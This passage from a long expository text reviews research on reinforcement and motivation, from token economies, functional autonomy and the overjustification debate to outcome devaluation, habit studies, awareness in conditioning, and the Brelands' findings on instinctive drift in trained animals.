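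When Wolfe first threw down white chips, which the chimpanzees could exchange for grapes, together with brass slugs, which they could not, the animals grabbed both equally eagerly. Within a few days they ignored the slugs. The white chips could still be exchanged for grapes, though, so nobody learned how long Moos would have kept collecting them if they couldn't.

The magazine describes one animal that sometimes traded without any obvious gain. Trader, a monkey from the San Diego zoo, learned that chips of different colors bought orange, peanuts, banana or bread. He would not eat bread, yet he sometimes handed over the chips that bought it. He also offered yellow chips that bought nothing, usually after he had eaten a lot of his favorite food. Trading may have become something he did for its own sake. But this was only one monkey, and attention from the person he traded with may also have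 been a reward.

### Tokens on a hospital ward

Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin introduced tokens on a psychiatric ward at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics* (Ayllon and Azrin, 1965) describes six experiments in which patients earned tokens for behavior that was useful on the ward. Patients could exchange the tokens for the chance to do things they often did when left to themselves, which fits Premack's rule for choosing reinforcers. *Token Reinforcement* (Allen and Kupfer, 2023) reports that the program covered self-care, work and attendance at activities, and that most of the patients improved greatly.

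Ayllon and Azrin suspended the arrangement and then restored it to check that it was the reason the patients worked. In one experiment, 44 patients did a total of about 45 hours of work a day on the ward while their tokens depended on it. The staff then gave them tokens whether they worked or not, and within three weeks the work had almost stopped. It recovered at once when the patients had to earn their tokens again. The other experiments followed the same pattern.

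This is good evidence that the tokens kept the patients working, and it shows that the patients had not come to want the work for itself. A patient who had learned to enjoy setting tables would have carried on for at least a while. We can't tell from this result whether the patients valued the tokens for themselves, because they could still buy things with the free ones. Allen and Kupfer say that in other reversals researchers removed the tokens or used unpaired ones, and they take the results as a sign of conditioned reinforcement.

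Skinner's idea of a generalized reinforcer predicts that if people can exchange tokens for many things, having plenty of one thing should not stop them from working for tokens. In a 2018 experiment summarized in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, researchers kept raising the amount of work that children with autism and developmental delays had to do for each reward, and recorded when they stopped. Two of the three children worked longest for tokens. Eating snacks before the session reduced how long two children would work for snacks, but not how long they would work for tokens. This fits the prediction, though only two children took part in this test. A 2023 experiment, also summarized by Behaviorist Book Club, found that tokens paired with other rewards could act as reinforcers, but less consistently than the primary rewards.

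Schools now use tokens widely, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes meta-analyses that report large effects in classrooms. It also cites a review of 96 published studies, only 18 of which described all the main parts of their procedure well enough for others to repeat it. So there is little doubt that tokens can change behavior while a program is running, but much less is known about which features matter or which changes last after it ends.

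### Skinner on what is good

Skinner thought this kind of research was also a science of values. *Psychological Foundations of Value Theory* (Rottschaefer, 1982) explains Skinner's view that "good" means positively reinforcing and "bad" means negatively reinforcing. On this view, "good" describes a relation between a thing and a person whose behavior it affects, much as "nourishing" does.

Rottschaefer argues that several philosophers misread Skinner as saying that good things are pleasant. Skinner separated reinforcing effects from feelings and denied that feelings cause behavior. Exercise may hurt now and still be good because of its effect on health. In Skinner's view, nutritious food is reinforcing because it keeps the body working well and helps the species survive, and its taste is at most a sign of these benefits.

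That answer helps with some awkward cases but creates another problem. Thorndike had already noticed that drunkenness satisfies people. Drink is good for a drunkard if "good" means whatever makes the behavior before it more frequent, but often bad for the same person if it means whatever helps people and their societies survive and flourish. Skinner, as Rottschaefer interprets him, relies on survival to avoid saying that cruelty is good for a sadist, and points to reinforcers common to the whole species. But this makes survival the moral standard, and somebody still has to explain why we should value it.

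The definition also leaves much of psychology unexplained. Evolution accounts for some reinforcers and pairing for others, but neither explains why one careful saver becomes a miser while another buys a boat. Juechems and Summerfield describe a related difficulty in reinforcement learning, which they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but an animal that eats an apple gets only a taste, and something in the animal must give that taste its value.

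### Allport's functional autonomy

Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist, also used the miser as an example in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), where he argued against the idea that adult motives draw their force from infant needs. He accepted that motives have histories. A sailor may first have gone to sea to earn a living, but if he later becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea, his old need for wages can't be sustaining that longing. The sea was once a means and has become an end, and its tie to the original motive is now "historical, not functional."

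Allport's other examples have the same form. A good workman can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work costs him money. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A mother at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears what the neighbors will think, but she comes to love the child and later stands by it even when the neighbors think she shouldn't.

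Pairing explains how the sea could have become attractive, but a conditioned reinforcer should fade once the thing that gave it value is gone, as Skinner's light did. Allport says the love of the sea may even grow. He knew the behaviorists' reply, that scattered reminders keep old responses alive. For example, an angler who has always fished in fine weather might feel like fishing whenever the barometer is high. Allport thought this could happen but was trivial, because the explanation left people's strongest interests to chance and did not account for how they overcome obstacles to pursue them.

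The everyday cases are persuasive descriptions but weak evidence. The banker may have loved the sea from the start for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. He may also enjoy telling stories about it, which would be a current reward that Allport did not count. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the want from its beginning and control what else was maintaining it.

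Allport cited some experiments with rats. Rats that learned a habit when hungry often still performed it after eating all they wanted. Rats trained on a long and difficult path kept using it for a time, even after they had learned a shorter one. In another experiment, the experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears much more than normal, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation.

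None of these shows that a want can outlast its original cause, only that behavior can. A rat that runs to food it doesn't need could simply have a strong habit, as Thorndike's theory of bonds would predict. Allport treated "old and useless habits" as having power in their own right and did not separate them from goals. Wolfe's test with the handle or Miller's with the wheel would have been more useful, because both required the animal to do something new to get what it wanted.

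Allport's critics asked why, if means turn into ends with practice, people don't develop a passion for walking or getting dressed, which they practice every day. Allport conceded the point and revised his theory to say that a skill drives behavior only while it is still imperfect. A small child will therefore practice talking for its own sake, but an adult will not. On this view, art, science and love last as motives because nobody ever finishes them. The revised theory fits the scholar and the craftsman quite well. It fits the miser less well because hoarding is not difficult, although a miser can always have more money.

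### Monkeys that solved puzzles for nothing

Allport's examples began with an ordinary reward that later dropped out. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, reported cases in which there had never been such a reward. In an experiment published in 1950 with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer, four rhesus monkeys had mechanical puzzles in their cages for twelve days, each a latch made of a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys received nothing for opening a latch, and the experimenters put it back together afterward.

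The monkeys learned to open the latches quickly and with few mistakes, and did far better than four others without this practice. When the experimenters later put food inside the puzzle, it tended to disrupt the skill. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate things, as basic as hunger.

Hull's theory has trouble explaining this result because the monkeys were not relieving any obvious bodily need. Psychologists can keep the theory by adding manipulation to the list of drives, and exploration too after Miller's failed attempt with hunger. But if they add a drive whenever an animal does something without reward, no result could count against the claim that all learning depends on drives. Skinner's version has less trouble because he allowed that anything might reinforce behavior, including the movement of a latch.

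Harlow's experiments with monkeys don't directly support Allport either, because the monkeys may have been born with their interest in puzzles rather than acquiring it. The experiments do show that unlearned interests go beyond hunger, thirst, sex and pain. An adult's love of chess could therefore have grown out of an early liking for working things out, rather than out of the need for food.

### Prizes that reduce interest

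In a study published in 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested whether rewarding nursery school children for something they already enjoyed would make them enjoy it less. The pairing account suggests the opposite, because an activity that regularly leads to something good should become more attractive. If opening a latch is already enjoyable, for example, adding a prize should make it more so.

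One experiment involved 51 children who already liked drawing with felt-tip markers. Some agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest got no certificate. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the markers out during free play without offering a prize. Children who had expected a certificate spent about 8.6 percent of their time drawing, compared with 18.1 percent for those who had received it as a surprise and 16.7 percent for those who had received nothing.

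The children who got a certificate as a surprise drew as much as ever, so the certificate itself did no harm. The children who drew less afterwards were those who had drawn in order to get one. Lepper and his colleagues suggested that these children came to see drawing as something one does for a prize, and so had less reason to draw when there wasn't one. This is nearly the reverse of functional autonomy, because an activity that had been an end became more of a means.

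Behaviorists reasonably objected that, by Skinner's test, a certificate is a reinforcer only if it makes drawing more frequent, and nobody had shown that it did. The children also got it just once, whereas reinforcement normally involves repeated rewards over many sessions. So the experiment is evidence about promised prizes and does not contradict the law of effect as Skinner stated it. But it is evidence against the view that rewarding an activity will always teach people to value it.

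Dozens of similar experiments followed. Their results differed, and researchers argued for years over how to combine them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce interest and that praise increases it. They found a small negative effect only when people expected a material reward just for doing a task, however well they did it, and they advised teachers not to worry much about using rewards.

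Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. One of their objections was that the earlier analysis had combined interesting tasks with boring ones, where people have no interest to lose. With interesting tasks, expected rewards reduced how much people later chose to do the activity. The reduction was 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 when it was for finishing and 0.28 when it was for doing well. Praise raised later interest by about a third of a standard deviation overall, though not reliably in children.

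Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko answered in 2001 with an analysis of 145 experiments. Both sides now found that an expected material reward for merely doing an interesting task tends to reduce later interest, and that praise can raise it. Cameron's group also found that rewarding people for boring tasks increased the time they later spent on those tasks. The two sides still disagreed mainly about rewards for doing well. Deci's group found that these usually harm interest, while Cameron's found that they are harmless or even helpful when people earn them by meeting a clear standard.

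That dispute has narrowed but not ended. In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford pooled four decades of research on a slightly different outcome, how well people perform. They found that interest in a task and incentives both predict performance, with interest mattering more for quality and incentives more for quantity. Rewards do undermine interest in some cases, depending on whether people already liked the activity, whether they expected the reward and what they had to do to earn it.

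The finding on boring tasks fits the example of Allport's student, who took a course for convenience and grew to love it. Reward may get people to try an activity for long enough to discover what is interesting about it, in which case the lasting want comes from the activity itself. A pairing theorist would say instead that the activity had taken on some of the reward's value. Most of these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations because they measure interest once, soon after the reward stops, rather than over months or years.

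### Goals that have value at once

The reward's effect on the student, whatever it was, took time. Pairing makes something valuable gradually, and only when that thing is paired with an existing reward. People can also adopt a goal in a moment, because someone asks them to or because they decide to see whether they can do it.

Some of the older evidence comes from experiments Allport cited, in which people returned to an interrupted task even against considerable opposition. In others, people who had casually taken up a trivial task found it hard to put out of mind until they had finished. Allport also cited a finding that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones, but Romain Ghibellini and Beat Meier pooled the later experiments in 2025 and found no general advantage in memory. They did confirm that people tend to go back and finish interrupted tasks. Nobody had rewarded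 these people for completing that particular task, so its pull on them can't have come from a history of pairing with reward.

Samuel McDougle and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2022. People chose between two options, each of which led more often to one of two outcomes. The outcomes were points in some rounds and abstract images in others. Before each choice in the image rounds, the experimenters told people which image to treat as the goal. The images were new every time, so none could have gained value through earlier rewards. People still learned to choose the option that more often led to the goal image, so the image acted as a reinforcer within seconds of being named the goal.

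Juechems and Summerfield offer a theory of how this might work. They extend Hull's idea of a set level from water and food to goals such as financial stability or professional status. The reward for an act is then the amount by which it brings a person closer to the goal. If x is the person's present state, x′ the state after the act and g the goal, the simplest version is:

reward = distance(x, g) − distance(x′, g)

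Suppose an animal is two units short of water and one unit short of food. Its distance from the goal is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. One unit of water reduces that to 1.41, a reward of about 0.82, and one unit of food reduces it to 2, a reward of about 0.24, so the animal should take the water. By the same formula, a person who decides to climb a mountain has a new goal g, and each step toward the summit is rewarding from then on, even though reaching it brings no food.

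A defender of pairing can answer that people have been praised all their lives for doing what others ask and finishing what they start. Although the image in McDougle's experiment was new, success was familiar, and it may be the most general reinforcer of all. This history could well explain why people care about reaching a goal that an experimenter sets, but not how an instruction leads them to value one image over the other before either has come with a reward. A person can only do that by understanding the instruction and keeping the goal in mind while choosing.

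## Experiments showing that animals and people learn more than responses

Psychologists who suspected that rats also act on knowledge could not give them instructions the way McDougle's team did with people. Instead, they let a rat learn a task, then changed what it knew about the result, or how much it wanted the result, without letting it practice the task. Finally, they returned the rat to the task and watched what it did.

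If the rat has learned only links between situations and responses, the news should make no difference at first, because such links change only when the rat responds and something follows. A rat that knows what its response leads to can change its behavior at once. The first few responses are therefore the most useful for telling these possibilities apart. In the best-controlled versions, the experimenters also withhold the reward during the test so that the rat can't learn from it.

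### Learning a maze without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran two groups of rats through a maze. One group always found food in the goal box at the end. The other found nothing there at first and did not seem to learn much. When Blodgett began putting food in the box for the second group, they quickly caught up with the first. He concluded that they had been learning the maze all along and had shown it only once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

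*Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes the best-known version, which Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. They ran rats through a maze made of a long chain of T-shaped junctions and counted the dead ends each rat entered. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food. A third found none until day 11. On day 12, the third group made about as few errors as the first, and possibly fewer.

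Response strengthening does not easily explain this result. On day 11 the rats were still entering dead ends on the way to the food, so a reward that strengthened whatever came before it would have strengthened some of the wrong turns too.

But a defender of strengthening can explain latent learning in several ways. Being lifted from the maze may have been a small reward, enough to build weak links every day. In Hull's later theory, a bigger reward makes an animal perform an existing habit more vigorously, so the food could have brought out habits the rats already had. Blaisdell points out that food in a previously empty box is also a new event, which might have quickly reinforced new responses in the ordinary way. Latent learning is good evidence that an animal can learn more than it shows, but weaker evidence about what it has learned.

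Another experiment from Tolman's laboratory is harder to explain by the strengthening of responses. Rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash and on the tenth run found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the eleventh run they slowed to below the speed of rats that had always found seeds. The weaker reward can't fully explain this, because the other group ran faster for the same seeds. The rats behaved as if they had expected mash. According to Blaisdell, simulations of the law of effect do not reproduce this behavior.

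### Tolman's cognitive map

Tolman thought that a rat exploring a maze learns what comes after what, so that at one corner it expects the next. In 1948 he called the result a cognitive map, meaning an animal's knowledge of its surroundings, which it can acquire without reward and later use to plan a route, even one it has never taken.

Two years earlier, he and his colleagues had tested whether rats could find a new route to food. The rats first learned to reach the food by an indirect path. The researchers then blocked this path and opened 18 others that radiated from the starting table. The most popular, chosen by just over a third of the rats, led almost straight to where the food had been. But the food had been near a lamp, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* points out that textbooks leave out the follow-up studies,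 so readers easily take this experiment as conclusive. The later evidence is mixed, and some researchers have proposed dropping the idea of a cognitive map.

In 1949, Tolman and Henry Gleitman trained rats in a T-shaped maze with food at both ends. One goal box was always dark and the other always lit. The experimenters then shocked the rats in a dark place in a separate room. Back in the maze, the rats avoided the turn that led to the dark box. That turn had never led to a shock, so the rats must have learned something about what lay at the end of it.

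These rats needed to know only what each turn led to, so they could do without a map of the room. The same kind of knowledge could guide a rat that has a lever instead of a maze.

### Spoiling the reward

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an early and influential experiment on outcome devaluation in 1981. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets until the rats pressed energetically. They then withdrew the lever, gave the rats free pellets for 15 minutes, and injected one group with lithium chloride, a poison that causes nausea. By the third such session, none of the injected rats would eat the pellets. A day later they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start.

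The lever was absent on the days when the rats were poisoned, so no rat had ever pressed it and then felt sick. The illness could not have weakened a link between the lever and pressing, so a pure stimulus-response account predicts that both groups would start pressing at the same rate. To press less, a rat had to learn separately that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now disgusting, and then combine the two. Most researchers accept an explanation of this kind, though a few do not.

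In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla answered the objection that the rats had come to dislike everything about the chamber because they had been ill there. Each of their rats learned to press a lever and to pull a chain. One act earned pellets and the other earned sugar solution. When the experimenters poisoned one of the two foods, the rats did less of the act that had earned it and carried on with the other. A general dislike of the chamber would have reduced both acts.

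Bernard Balleine and Dickinson got a similar result in 1998 without poison. They let rats fill up on one of two flavored solutions for an hour, and the rats then pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavor.

Blaisdell notes, however, that in most cases a rat has to encounter the spoiled food again before working less for it. Apparently a rat does not automatically know that it no longer wants something and has to find out by trying it.

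These experiments show that rats press levers in order to get something they want, which is more than Thorndike or Skinner would have said. The rats learned how to get sugar, but the experiments do not show that training made them want it, since rats like sugar without any training.

Yael Niv, Daphna Joel and Peter Dayan used an imaginary maze in 2006 to show how the two kinds of learning differ. A rat turns left or right and then left or right again. Going left first leads to boxes with rewards of 0 and 4, and going right first leads to boxes with rewards of 2 and 3. With enough practice, either kind of learner will go left and then right to get the 4.

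Now suppose someone puts the rat directly into the best box, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 1. A learner that stores only a value for each turn will keep going left, because it has not made those turns since the change. It may need many runs to correct the stored values. A learner that knows where each turn leads and what each box contains can work out that the best reward is now 3, and will go right both times on the next run. Researchers call this second kind of learning model-based, because it uses a model of the environment, and the first kind model-free.

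### Habits after long practice

In 1982 Adams repeated the poisoning experiment with different amounts of training. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses before he paired the pellets with illness, and others made 500. In the test without pellets, the rats trained for 100 presses pressed much less if the pellets had been paired with illness. The pairing had little effect on the rats trained for 500 presses, which if anything pressed more vigorously. Control groups showed that the extra training did not by itself change how fast the rats pressed.

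The rats with 500 presses behaved as Thorndike's theory predicts. They pressed for a food they would no longer eat, as though the lever itself set off the pressing. Harvey Carr and John Watson had seen something similar in 1908, when rats that knew a maze well ran into the end wall after the experimenters shortened an alley. A pure stimulus-response account can therefore explain the behavior of the rats with 500 presses, but not that of the rats with 100.

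Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals can both plan and use stored values, and that they follow whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning works better early on, because a rat needs little experience to learn that pressing a lever brings a food pellet. Stored values take longer to become accurate, but with enough practice they become the better guide, because planning is prone to mistakes and shortcuts. On this account, habit is an efficient way to act when the world stays the same.

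### Trying to produce habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that they had repeated Adams's result with human volunteers. People in a brain scanner pressed keys for two kinds of snack, some for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

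Other researchers could not get the same effect. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, published five failed attempts from two research groups that had been struggling with the problem separately. In one of them, people pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then unplugged the electrodes on one wrist in full view and checked whether people still pressed the pedal for that side. The five experiments differed in what people worked for and how long they practiced:

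| What people worked for | Participants | Training trials per cue |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 |
| Points | 43 | 32 or 160 |
| Snacks | 64 | 12 or 72 |
| Snacks | 51 | 16 or 96 |

People sometimes responded for things that had lost their value, but longer practice did not make them do so more often. In the last experiment, people who had trained for three days were more likely to report pressing without having to remember to, but they stopped pressing for the unwanted snack as readily as the others.

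The participants may have practiced too little. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. The tasks also differed from the one Adams used, in which rats had a single lever. Rats that choose between two responses during training can remain sensitive to devaluation even after long practice. People may also form habits and then override them when they have time to think.

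Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, one at several sites and one in a scanner, also found no effect of longer training. But in both, many people kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, however long they had trained. The researchers suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day of training is enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that these people still wanted the snack. Someone who is full can easily decide to collect more food for later.

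To test this, they replaced the snacks with money. After one group had trained for one day and another for three, one of the two outcomes began to cost people money instead of earning it. Both groups reduced their pressing for that outcome by similar amounts. Of the 107 participants, 71 adjusted their behavior strongly and 36 adjusted it less. People with more training were more likely to adjust strongly, which is the opposite of what a habit account predicts.

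People who adjusted their pressing less also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant, as if they had not fully understood that it now cost them money. How well the devaluation had worked correlated modestly (0.32) with how much people changed their pressing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the two earlier experiments and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less reduced their pressing less. So at least some of the people who seemed to press out of habit were probably working for something they still wanted.

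Another standard test for habits reverses the connection between response and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward from arriving. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that this test does not reveal habits in people either.

People do still have habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people made the old, well-practiced response when they had to answer very quickly, but the correct one when they had longer to prepare. De Wit and colleagues also describe a field experiment with stale popcorn. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it in a cinema, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. The cinema seems to have triggered the eating, much as a lever might trigger pressing. However, the habit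 had formed over years of ordinary life, outside the experimenters' control.

### Learning without noticing

Thorndike had used inkblots to argue that reward works even on people who don't know what earns it. William Brewer, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, reviewed the research on conditioning in adults and concluded that there was no convincing evidence that it is automatic and unconscious. In *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter he sent to everyone in his department with a draft of the review, he argued that only a theory with concepts such as awareness and expectancy could explain the results. He published the review in 1974.

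Some experiments in the review used a simpler version of the rat studies' logic. Experimenters paired a signal with a shock until people's skin reacted to the signal alone, then told them there would be no more shocks. The reaction dropped at once, without the many trials that gradual weakening would need.

Brewer concluded that people in these experiments work out what leads to what and then respond accordingly. This is difficult to test with a task that invites people to work things out. In *Learning without thinking*, Boakes (2009) argues that better evidence for simpler forms of learning comes from cases where people are unable or unlikely to think about how the events are related.

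Lieberman et al. (1998), in *Reinforcement without awareness*, told volunteers that the experiment was about extrasensory perception and asked them to say which of two words the experimenter was thinking of. The experimenter actually judged answers correct or incorrect by how loudly the volunteers spoke. The volunteers increasingly spoke at the rewarded loudness, though they reported no awareness of any connection between their behavior and the results.

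In a companion paper, Lieberman et al. rewarded people for choosing whichever word contained a double letter. People again learned without reporting that they had noticed the rule. They did not learn if the experimenters encouraged them to test irrelevant hypotheses or seated them in an uncomfortable chair. Lieberman and his colleagues guessed that this kind of learning requires people to be relaxed.

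These results count against the strongest form of Brewer's claim. They are not decisive, because a volunteer may have had a wrong idea that happened to help. Someone who thought telepathy works best with confidence, for example, might have spoken louder without suspecting that loudness mattered. A similar explanation is harder to imagine for double letters.

Other researchers have tried to remove awareness of the cue itself by flashing a symbol briefly between two patterns, called masks, so that people do not consciously see it. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* that people could use rewards and punishments to learn which masked symbols to respond to, even though they could not tell the symbols apart when asked. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora,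 Yeomans and colleagues (2021) adjusted the exposure time for each person and checked awareness on every trial. With these stricter controls, they found evidence that people did not learn.

In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) then tested whether people could use what they had already learned about symbols they could no longer see. Volunteers had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. On a scale where zero means guessing, they scored 2.90 when they could see the symbols and 0.03 when they could not. When the experimenters masked symbols that the volunteers had learned in plain view, the volunteers could no longer respond to them correctly.

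This could still leave room for habits, which people supposedly perform without thinking. In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) gave people 400 trials of practice at taking or passing up pictures of ice cream, with 0.6 seconds to decide. They then changed which ice creams earned points. With visible symbols, people made more mistakes when the correct choice went against their training, as a habit should cause. With masked symbols, the 75 people in the analysis did no better than chance and showed no bias toward their old responses.

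So people seem to need to see a cue consciously before they can learn from reward how to respond to it. But masking also reduces how much information about the symbol reaches the brain, which could prevent learning regardless of awareness. The masking experiments don't contradict Lieberman's, because his volunteers heard their own voices and saw the words clearly but apparently didn't notice the connection with reward.

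### Chomsky against Skinner

While the experiments on awareness challenged behaviorism's account of simple conditioning tasks, the linguist Noam Chomsky challenged its extension to speech. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner had treated talking as operant behavior that listeners reinforce. In a 1959 review of the book, Chomsky argued that terms such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have a clear meaning in experiments with pigeons but lose it when applied to conversation.

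Chomsky argued that Skinner could identify the stimulus for a remark only after hearing the remark, so the stimulus did not explain it. If someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch," Skinner would attribute the remark to some subtle property of the picture. If the same person had said instead that it was hanging too low, or that it clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have had to name a different property. Chomsky made a similar complaint about reinforcement, which Skinner extended to people who talk to themselves and to authors who write for readers not yet born. Chomsky also pointed out that children learn, without careful teaching, to produce and understand sentences they have never met before. He thought an explanation had to include what the child brings to the task and the system of grammar the child acquires.

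The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale defended Skinner in a 1970 reply. He argued that *Verbal Behavior* offered the hypothesis that the laws of operant conditioning also cover speech, and that Chomsky had shown only that nobody had tested it. He also complained that much of the review attacked ideas Skinner did not hold, such as Hull's drive theory. He thought that a remark about the painting depends on many things, including who is listening and what has just been said, so we should not expect one property of the painting to determine it.

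MacCorquodale was right that Chomsky had partly confused Skinner with Hull, and that an untested hypothesis is not necessarily false. But his answer about the painting made the hypothesis harder to test. Meehl's Martian could test the seeds in one task and predict their effect in another, but Skinner had no comparable way to measure what controls a remark before someone makes it. The point about new sentences was also hard to answer, because a history of reward for particular sentences does not explain how a child chooses the words for a new one.

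### What psychology abandoned

In his 1972 letter, Brewer described the range of opinion among his colleagues. The view at one end was that the laws of conditioning explain all thinking, and the view in the middle was that they explain only simple behavior. Brewer was arguing for the view at the other end, that even simple conditioning needs a cognitive explanation. He placed his department somewhere between the first two views.

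Over the following decades, most of psychology moved toward Brewer's view and abandoned the rule against explaining behavior by expectations, knowledge and wants. Psychologists can now say that a rat stopped pressing because it expected a pellet and no longer wanted one, and they can test that explanation by spoiling the pellets.

Psychologists still accept that consequences change behavior. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever because pellets had followed pressing, and they pressed less because illness had followed the pellets. Psychologists also still use response strengthening, in a more limited role, to explain habit.

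These experiments still relied on behavior as evidence. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes the common story that Tolman renounced behaviorism in 1948 and announced a new science of the mind. Delmore reads him as reopening an old argument among behaviorists. This fits Tolman's method, since he inferred what rats expected from controlled experiments on where they ran.

### Memory in models of reward

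Psychologists who accept inner states still have to say what those states are. Researchers often model human learning from reward with a few running averages, one for each option. Each average represents the expected reward from that option and moves, after each result, part of the way toward the reward just received.

Suppose the estimate starts at zero and always moves halfway toward the latest reward. A person who gets 2 points and then none ends up with an estimate of 0.5, and so does a person who gets none and then 1 point. If the model stores nothing else, it has to predict the same next choice for both people, even though their experiences differed.

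Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested this kind of model on a large set of human choices. They replaced parts of it with neural networks, which could learn whatever rule best fit the data, but kept the overall structure simple enough to interpret, so they could check which parts a successful model needs. Successful models needed separate, flexible memory variables that could keep a richer record of the past than a running average does.

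The result suggests that running averages leave out something important, even in simple tasks where people choose for reward. It concerns how well models predict choices, so it does not show what people consciously remember or whether they plan ahead. Some earlier findings had also cast doubt on running averages as a measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that estimated how much each person relied on model-based learning and on model-free learning, which uses running averages of this kind. People who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value. How much people relied on model-free learning did not predict whether they kept responding for an outcome they no longer wanted.

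## Reports from animal trainers and experiments on innate limits

Critics of behaviorism also object to the idea that an animal can learn any response as easily as any other. Thorndike and Skinner never quite said this, but other psychologists came close. In 1956 Gregory Kimble wrote that almost anything an animal can do could be conditioned to any stimulus it can notice. If he was right, a trainer with enough food and patience could teach an animal almost any act its body allows.

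Keller and Marian Breland went into business on roughly that assumption. Pettit (2009) recounts in *The problem of raccoon intelligence in behaviourist America* that they studied under Skinner during the Second World War and then founded Animal Behavior Enterprises in Hot Springs, Arkansas, which trained performing animals with rewards instead of physical punishment. In 1951 they reported great success. Ten years later, in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they described a series of failures that their training had not led them to expect. By then they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, porpoises and whales.

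### The raccoon, the pigs and the chickens

The Brelands wanted a display in which a raccoon put coins in a piggy bank. They first gave it food for picking up a single coin, which it easily learned to do. Then they required it to drop the coin into a metal box. The raccoon had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food.

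Next the Brelands required two coins. The raccoon now spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. This brought no reward and delayed its food, but the rubbing got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up the display.

They described the rubbing as miserly, but the raccoon probably did not love money, as the misers who interested Skinner and Allport did. It seems to have handled the coins as if they were food. Captive raccoons dunk their food in water so persistently that Linnaeus named the species *lotor*, Latin for "washer." In the wild, rubbing may help a raccoon get the shell off a crayfish.

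Pigs had similar trouble. The Brelands trained them to carry large wooden coins several feet to a bank, usually four or five coins for each reward. A pig did this quickly and neatly at first, but over weeks or months it slowed down. On the way to the bank it would drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. The Brelands suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, but making it much hungrier didn't help. In the end the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

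In one chicken exhibit, the bird had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide to deliver it to a customer. About a fifth of the chickens began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, as if breaking open a seed pod. Other chickens swung a toy baseball bat by pulling a loop, and got food at the far end of their cage if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands took the cage away for photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field, though nobody had rewarded them for it.

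The Brelands called this pattern instinctive drift. When an animal has a strong instinctive behavior similar to the act it was taught, it gradually shifts toward the instinct, even if this delays or prevents the reward. In each case, the intruding act was part of how the species finds or prepares food, and it took more effort than the trained act and brought less reward.

The Brelands wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds before it got food, but more than half of the chickens scratched at the platform while they waited. The Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" act, in which a bird might make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a day. They conceded that Skinner could explain the scratching differently, as a superstition. But scratching is part of how chickens look for food, as pecking was for the pigeons studied by Staddon and Simmelhag, who extended their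 account to instinctive drift.

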